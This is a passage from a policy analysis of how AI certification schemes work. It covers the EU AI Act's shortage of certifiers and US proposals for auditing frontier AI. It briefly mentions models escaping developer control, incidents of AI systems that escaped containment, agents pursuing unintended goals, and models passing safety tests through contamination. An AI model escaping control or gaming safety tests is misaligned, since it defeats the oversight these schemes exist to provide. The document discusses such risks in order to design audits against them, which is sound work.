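The critics are right that changing the deadlines does not produce standards or trained auditors. Raposo's objection that the standards are too general is harder to assess because most of them do not exist yet. But the regulation also addresses the shortage directly through the codes, the single application and the temporary power for existing certifiers, and its exemption for existing systems keeps initial demand for certification low. If the Commission had left the original date in place, companies with new biometric systems would have needed a certifier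 in August 2026 and probably found none.

### Most high-risk systems need no certifier

The shortage of certifiers affects only part of the Act. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers assess their own systems, whether or not the standards are ready. These areas include recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, which are probably far more common uses of AI than identifying people at a distance. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas, but the Act requires it to consider first whether notified bodies have the capacity. This requirement makes a repeat of the medical device queue unlikely.

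The case for postponing everything at once is weaker for recruitment software than for biometrics. A company with recruitment software doesn't need a certifier (a "notified body"). Caroli argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that it could also have complied without harmonised standards, because they are voluntary and a provider can show compliance in other ways. Caroli concludes that the member states' delay in setting up enforcement matters more than the late standards. That is convincing for recruitment software but not for biometrics, where a company that lacks a standard to follow must find a certifier.

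Under self-assessment, nobody outside the company checks a system before it goes on sale, so job applicants and borrowers depend on the market surveillance authority's power to inspect it later. Where a country was late in naming that authority, they have neither check. The postponement gave those countries more time to name one, which may turn out to be its main benefit for most high-risk systems.

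### Can the new dates hold?

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Whether the Act meets that date will probably depend on the type of system.

The December 2027 date looks achievable for the seven self-assessed areas. Providers have EN 18286 for their internal procedures, a draft guide to what counts as high-risk, and a year to prepare. Missing standards would make their work more expensive and less certain, but would not stop them from selling their systems.

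It is doubtful that biometric systems can meet the same date. If an assessment takes a notified body a year, it would have to start now, and there may be no such body yet. The alternative is for the Commission to cite standards covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption. At that pace, the remaining standards would have to be finished by the end of August 2027 to be cited in time, and companies would need them months earlier to apply them. New biometric products will probably be delayed, while existing ones stay on sale under the exemption. This would favour established suppliers over newcomers, but it would not take existing products off the market, as a missed medical device deadline could.

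The August 2028 date for medical devices and other products can probably be met only if many existing certifiers qualify for the temporary power and keep it until they are designated.

| Date | What to watch |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Whether countries start designating notified bodies, and which codes those bodies receive |
| Summer 2027 | Whether the Commission has cited standards for Articles 8 to 15 |
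| 1 and 2 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product laws, and its rules on which AI requirements those laws already cover |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the Annex III areas |
| 28 January 2028 | Last day for existing product certifiers to apply for designation |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The rules due in August 2027 could reduce the work for product makers, because the Commission may limit an AI requirement where a product law already gives equal protection. But the duties begin only a year later, so a manufacturer whose assessment takes 13 months would have to start before seeing the rules.

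A second postponement would be visible in advance. The 2026 regulation took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a new date for biometric systems by late March 2027, and one for regulated products by late November 2027. The EU has moved faster in an emergency, passing the 2023 medical device extension in about ten weeks, so the absence of a proposal in spring 2027 would not rule out another delay. Companies that remember the medical device deadlines may well expect one, and if they put off their applications, the queue in 2028 will be longer.

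## What the earlier schemes predict for certifying frontier AI

The AI Act's certificates are for particular uses of AI, such as recognising faces. The general-purpose models behind many of these uses need no outside certificate in the EU, even if they are *frontier AI*, the most capable models at a given time. Most proposals for independent checks on frontier AI come from the United States and are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

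### California drops the reward

Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill, SB 813, proposed that California's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer that earned a certificate would gain protection in court. The standards would be voluntary, and a developer that stopped meeting them could lose its certificate, according to McNerney's office.

In March 2025, SB 813 offered civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". By May the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have helped a developer's defence without ending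 the case.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. Its official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lists no benefit for developers. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating *independent verification organisations*, after working groups have discussed standards and procedures. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. California will therefore have recognised verifiers, but it has given developers no evident legal reason to hire one.

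### Compulsory audits in Illinois and in Congress

Illinois's SB 315, also from 2026, requires frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. In California, the newly proposed Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more of them, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (7 December 2026).

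The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size, using their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who it covers | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any developer that has used, or started to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model | None |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit |
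| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Yearly audit, and continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The yearly auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The licensed verifier has to judge whether that framework is good enough, and reports at least every six months. As in ENISA's example of data retention, judging sufficiency takes far more expertise than checking compliance. The verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. For example, a verifier might have to weigh hoped-for medical advances against a small chance of a mass poisoning.

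A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers, who would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and have an adequate testing plan. The Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

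The verification section gives no similar protection to a developer with a good report. Developers would comply to avoid fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before a new Congress convenes in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The November elections may have improved its chances. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), the results could lead to a federal standard.

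### Anthropic's draft without licences

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been showing its draft bill to a few congressional offices when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, outside evaluators would periodically assess frontier developers and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to report it.

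*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that, under the draft bill, evaluators would need no licence and could certify their own competence. The Commerce Department could not set standards for them later. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, which would benefit every developer, whatever its evaluators found.

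Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The lax checks behind the privacy seal TRUSTe support this prediction. But the draft would let evaluators start work as soon as they had registered, avoiding the wait for approval that held up most of the earlier schemes.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply and considers it inadequate. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.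 The draft has not been introduced as a bill.

### Outside assessors already at work

Some frontier developers already let outsiders examine their models. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

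METR has also reviewed part of a developer's own safety case, the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) published an updated review in May and expected Anthropic's public report to change in line with it. In a licensed scheme, a verifier would do much the same work, but with a legal right to the documents.

METR said the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except in cases noted in its pilot report. But no law required the companies to give METR access, so any of them could refuse next time.

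Developers can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published in December 2023. It sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but gives little information about whether a particular model is dangerous. It could still reduce demand for a state certificate, because business customers already know ISO certificates from information security. The information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, has probably reduced demand for the GDPR's certification schemes in the same way.

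### Four predictions

The earlier regimes suggest what will happen to these proposals if legislators reuse the same designs. Each prediction below comes with a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers will seek a voluntary certificate that brings no legal or commercial benefit | GDPR certificates, data-sharing labels | By the end of 2029, most very large developers have hired a verifier designated by California without any law requiring it |
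| If a compulsory scheme has a fixed start date but too few verifiers, legislators will postpone it | Medical devices, the AI Act | The date holds, and every developer covered has a report on time |
| Criteria that take years to approve will be out of date when adopted | EU product security scheme, AI Act standards | Evaluators at the time of adoption find no serious risk that the criteria omit |
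| Verifiers that a few developers choose and pay will seldom report serious faults | TRUSTe, eClinicalWorks | Published reports regularly identify serious faults, and developers keep the verifiers that found them |

Frontier AI differs from data protection or medical devices in ways that could upset each of these predictions.

### Would developers volunteer?

The strongest reason to doubt the prediction about voluntary certificates is public opinion. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 per cent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 per cent wanted safety guardrails. Few people feel as strongly about ordinary business software, such as payroll systems. An AI developer that wants to reassure customers or legislators might well pay for a certificate that no law requires.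 Some developers have already given METR access, which shows that they want outside scrutiny.

A developer can get much of the public credit for outside assessment by inviting assessors, without applying for a certificate. METR's pilot produced a report on risks, so METR had no certificate to refuse. In a formal scheme, the verifier applies criteria approved by someone else, and a refused or withdrawn certificate would embarrass the developer. Distrust has also not stopped people from using AI products, so it may put more pressure on legislators than on sales.

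Uptake is also harder to interpret for frontier AI, because few companies are eligible and it matters more which ones stay out than how many join. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the FRONTIER Act focused on a "handful of companies", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. If seven companies are eligible and four get certificates, the scheme has reached more than half of its market, a far larger share than any GDPR scheme has reached. But the other three might include the most careless developer, whose model could do the most harm.

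California's scheme may also attract customers because of Illinois. A developer that must pay for an annual audit in Illinois may prefer an auditor recognized by California, since the audit would meet the Illinois requirement and also count in the developer's favor in California. A compulsory rule elsewhere would then have saved the scheme from disuse, much as a compulsory rule for routers probably helped Singapore's label. A fair test of voluntary demand should therefore exclude audits that Illinois requires.

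### Would the deadlines hold?

The FRONTIER Act has an unusual safeguard against a shortage of verifiers. Very large developers must hire one within a year, but the year starts only when the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with capacity to take a client. Under the Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, the manufacturers' deadline approached while certifiers were still waiting for designation.

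The length of the wait depends on the licensing. The bill allows 180 days to write the rules. The first American certifiers of health records software needed about two months after that to gain authorisation, and at that speed the duty to hire a verifier would begin about 20 months after enactment. The EU's most recent medical device certifiers needed 745 days. At that speed the total would be

180 + 745 + 365 = 1,290 days,

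or about three and a half years. No deadline would be missed in either case, so Congress would have no reason to postpone anything. But if the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin, and the most important part of the law would be dormant without breaching any deadline.

The safeguard also has a gap, because a single licence starts the one-year deadline for every developer. Suppose seven companies need a verifier and the only licensed one has staff for two. The other five then have a year to find another verifier, which may not exist, and face daily fines after that. The Under Secretary would probably not enforce the rule, which would in effect postpone it unofficially. It would be safer to start the year only when the licensed verifiers can serve every covered developer. Subcontracting, which the bill allows, would help only if there were enough specialists to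 hire.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would provide an early warning by reporting every year on how many verifiers hold a licence, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps others out. The EU had no such regular report when it designed the medical device rules, and only surveys of notified bodies revealed how long the queue was.

Frontier AI has an advantage here because evaluators such as METR already do similar work. The Under Secretary could give them provisional licences, much as the American health records programme let its first certifiers start without accreditation. But the requirement to be independent of the industry might exclude them. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI supplied the credits for METR's investigation of a hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,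 that involved OpenAI. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI *tokens* (the units in which developers charge for using their models).

A strict regulator could treat those credits as industry funding. The bill could solve this problem because it would require developers to give verifiers the access they reasonably need. Credits required by law are not a favour, and the rules could require developers to provide them free of charge. Before the first evaluators apply, the regulations would need to make clear that such credits do not count as industry funding.

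The yearly audits for large developers have a fixed deadline of one year after enactment, which seems likely to hold. Auditors need no licence, and they check whether a company has followed its own framework. Accounting and security firms could probably learn to do this, although the bill requires auditors to have access to specialists in frontier safety.

### Would the criteria be out of date?

The EU's product security scheme took more than four years to adopt, and the first harmonised standard for the AI Act took more than three. The Commission asked for that standard in 2023, when the best-known AI products were chatbots. By the time it was ready, METR was assessing agents that work inside AI companies with access to the companies' systems.

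The American bills show the problem on a shorter timescale. The FRONTIER Act dates from July 2026. By October, Hashim credited Anthropic's draft with improvements on it, including ways to handle a model that escapes containment and the risks of AI that automates AI research, even though Hashim thought the draft much weaker overall. People who follow the subject closely wrote the FRONTIER Act, but its gaps became clear within three months, a period that included several incidents with AI systems that had escaped control.

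The FRONTIER Act therefore leaves test methods out of the statute. To get a licence, a verifier submits a plan setting out its own methods and how it will keep them up to date, and it loses the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. The advocacy group Fathom argues that this lets competing verifiers improve their methods while the government judges the results. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for the same flexibility. Both make a good case, because updating a plan needs one official's approval, whereas changing an EU standard involves standards bodies, the Commission and often the member states.

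Frontier AI is also difficult to certify for reasons besides speed. Tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain "notoriously difficult" to build, and experts disagree about which risks matter most, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). An assessor can check whether a home router ships with a shared default password, but no comparable check exists for whether a model would help a determined terrorist. Two licensed verifiers using different methods might reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the Under Secretary would have no settled standard for deciding which was right.

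Developers who know the tests in advance can also pass them without meeting the underlying requirements, as eClinicalWorks was alleged to have done. An AI model could pass a safety test that it should fail if its training data included material resembling the test, even if nobody intended to cheat. Verifiers will need to keep some tests secret and replace them often, which is easier under a licence than under a published standard.

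The prediction applies more strongly to laws that define detailed criteria than to laws that license verifiers. How strongly it applies to California's law depends on whether the law's working groups agree on general procedures or on detailed standards. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, commenting on the bill's 2025 version, warned against deciding the rules too early. That is a reason to review the standards every year, as the FRONTIER Act would require for its minimum rules on safety frameworks.

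### Who can afford to give a bad report?

The small number of customers need not discourage certifiers of frontier AI, because frontier developers can pay far more than an archive company. In the earlier example, a certifier of archives needed 21 certificates to cover its costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier employs 30 specialists at $500,000 each, or $15 million a year. Five clients could cover that by paying $3 million each. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for very large developers works out at about $3.3 billion a year, so the fee would be about 0.09 per cent of the smallest eligible budget.

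Entry is therefore affordable, but each client provides a fifth of the verifier's income. If one leaves after a critical report, the verifier loses $3 million and can no longer pay six of its specialists. A certifier with hundreds of small clients loses very little income if it refuses one.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both ban paying for a favourable result, but this does not remove the pressure on verifiers to please developers. A developer can pay the agreed fee in full and hire another verifier the next year. The Transparency Coalition compares AI verifiers with accounting firms, which stake their reputation on each signature, and mentions Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen's collapse must have frightened other auditors, but the risk to its own reputation had not stopped it from approving the accounts.

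Public reports would make the prediction easy to check. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of every assessment, and verifiers would have to list any serious weaknesses. After three years, anyone could count the reports that listed a serious weakness and see whether those developers then changed verifier. A low count could mean that verifiers were lenient or that developers had improved. The Under Secretary could order checks by a second verifier at any time, and these would help to tell which explanation was right.

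A stronger remedy would be to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. The government could assign verifiers at random, or for fixed terms, and pay them from a levy on all developers. A verifier could then write a critical report without losing income. Developers might object that an assigned verifier could be less competent, or that a hostile administration could use the assignments against a company. Mowshowitz, as quoted by Hashim, believes Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Random assignment from a list of licensed verifiers would address that fear better than assignment by an official.

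### Designs that might avoid dormancy

Five designs could give developers a reason to seek certification or make sure that someone is available to certify them.

| Design | Closest precedent | Advantage for frontier AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability protection | California's 2025 bill | Valuable to companies that face large claims | Victims bear more of the losses |
| Purchasing rule | Cyber Essentials | Needs no new duty on developers | Governments may depend on the suppliers they would have to exclude |
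| Insurance | None among the six regimes | Insurers lose money if checks are weak | Almost no past claims from which to set a price |
| Public certifier | Device labels in Singapore, Germany and Finland | Does not depend on developers' fees | Competes with AI companies for staff |
| Licensed evaluators | Permanent US health records programme | Uses organisations that already do the work | Dormant until somebody gets a licence |

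A purchasing rule worked in Britain because most suppliers could get Cyber Essentials cheaply and the government could easily replace any that refused. Neither condition holds for frontier AI. If only a few models can do a job and none has a certificate, an agency would have to go without or ask for an exemption. The planned American rule on smart devices has the same problem. A purchasing rule for frontier AI should therefore take effect only after at least two developers have been certified.

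Insurance would give a private company a financial interest in strict checks, because an insurer pays for the accidents that weak checks fail to prevent. But insurers need data on past losses, and there is none for the kind of catastrophe these bills aim to prevent. The losses could also exceed what any insurer can pay. Insurance looks more promising for the many businesses that use AI than for the few that develop frontier models. An insurer could reasonably ask an archive company like Tarn whether its AI supplier had passed an assessment. If insurers asked this often enough, they might create the commercial demand that the GDPR's certificates lack.

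A public certifier would remove the problem of dependent verifiers and, judging by the device labels, an agency that does the work itself can open a scheme within months. The small number of applicants also suits a public body. ENISA's nine certification posts could hardly inspect every cloud provider in Europe, but a few dozen experts might cover seven developers. Hiring those experts would be difficult because AI companies pay specialists far more than governments do. A public certifier would also be open to political pressure, either to approve a favoured company or to obstruct one that had fallen out with the administration.

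Licensing seems the most practical of the five for the next few years, provided that existing evaluators can qualify quickly. It works best when combined with a duty to hire a verifier, because licensing alone creates a supply of verifiers but no demand for them. California has set up licensing without that duty, Illinois requires audits without licensing, and the FRONTIER Act would combine the two. The closest precedent, the permanent health records programme, also combined approved certifiers with strong demand, created by federal payments.

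### Does liability protection reward weak certificates?

Liability protection is the most tempting way for a government to fill an empty register, because it costs the government almost nothing. The main objection is that it gives developers a financial reason to choose the easiest certifier. An example shows when this is true. Suppose a developer expects $100 million in successful claims against it while its certificate is valid. A careful audit would cost $60 million, mostly for fixing faults and delaying a product, and a lenient audit would cost $10 million.

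| | Careful audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the audit | $60 million | $10 million |
| Claims avoided under full immunity | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Gain under full immunity** | **$40 million** | **$90 million** |
| Claims avoided under a presumption that courts can reject | $80 million | $20 million |
| **Gain under the presumption** | **$20 million** | **$10 million** |

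Full immunity is worth the same whichever certifier the developer uses, so the developer chooses the lenient one and gains an extra $50 million. Injured people get no compensation, and a later investigation of the audit would not help them. Under the presumption, the developer chooses the stricter certifier, but only because courts in this example recognise most lenient audits as inadequate. If a lenient certificate defeated more than 30 per cent of claims, the developer would choose the lenient certifier again. Judges and juries could easily be fooled more often than that, because they would have to assess the quality of a safety audit in a field where experts disagree about how to measure safety.

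Government checks on certifiers would remove the worst ones but are less likely to catch a merely lenient one, because catastrophes are rare and a certifier can approve risky models for years before anything goes wrong. California's 2025 bill required private certifiers to submit a plan for reducing risk and to avoid conflicts of interest, and the Attorney General could have refused a weak plan. The FRONTIER Act would go further, since a certifier could lose its licence over unsafe models it had approved.

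A law could also limit the protection by excluding claims where the developer hid information from its certifier, or by covering only damages above a fixed amount, so that the developer would still pay something for every accident. If the developer in the example remained liable for the first half of its claims, full immunity for the rest would be worth $50 million. The developer would then lose $10 million by choosing a careful audit but still gain $40 million from a lenient one. Reducing the reward therefore limits the harm to victims without making careful audits more attractive, and a small enough reward would attract only lenient ones.

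Making certifiers liable for careless work would discourage developers from choosing lenient ones, because a lenient certifier would have to charge for the risk. The FRONTIER Act instead gives its verifiers near-immunity, presumably because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any non-profit evaluator, and few would enter the market if they could be sued for it. Congress could instead cap verifiers' liability at a few times their annual fee, so that careless work could still cost them money without bankrupting them.

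Legislators reward certification mainly to attract volunteers, whom they need when there are too many firms to regulate directly. Millions of organisations could apply for a GDPR certificate, but probably fewer than ten companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. With so few companies, all of them large, a legislature can require each one to accept an independent assessment and still let injured people sue.
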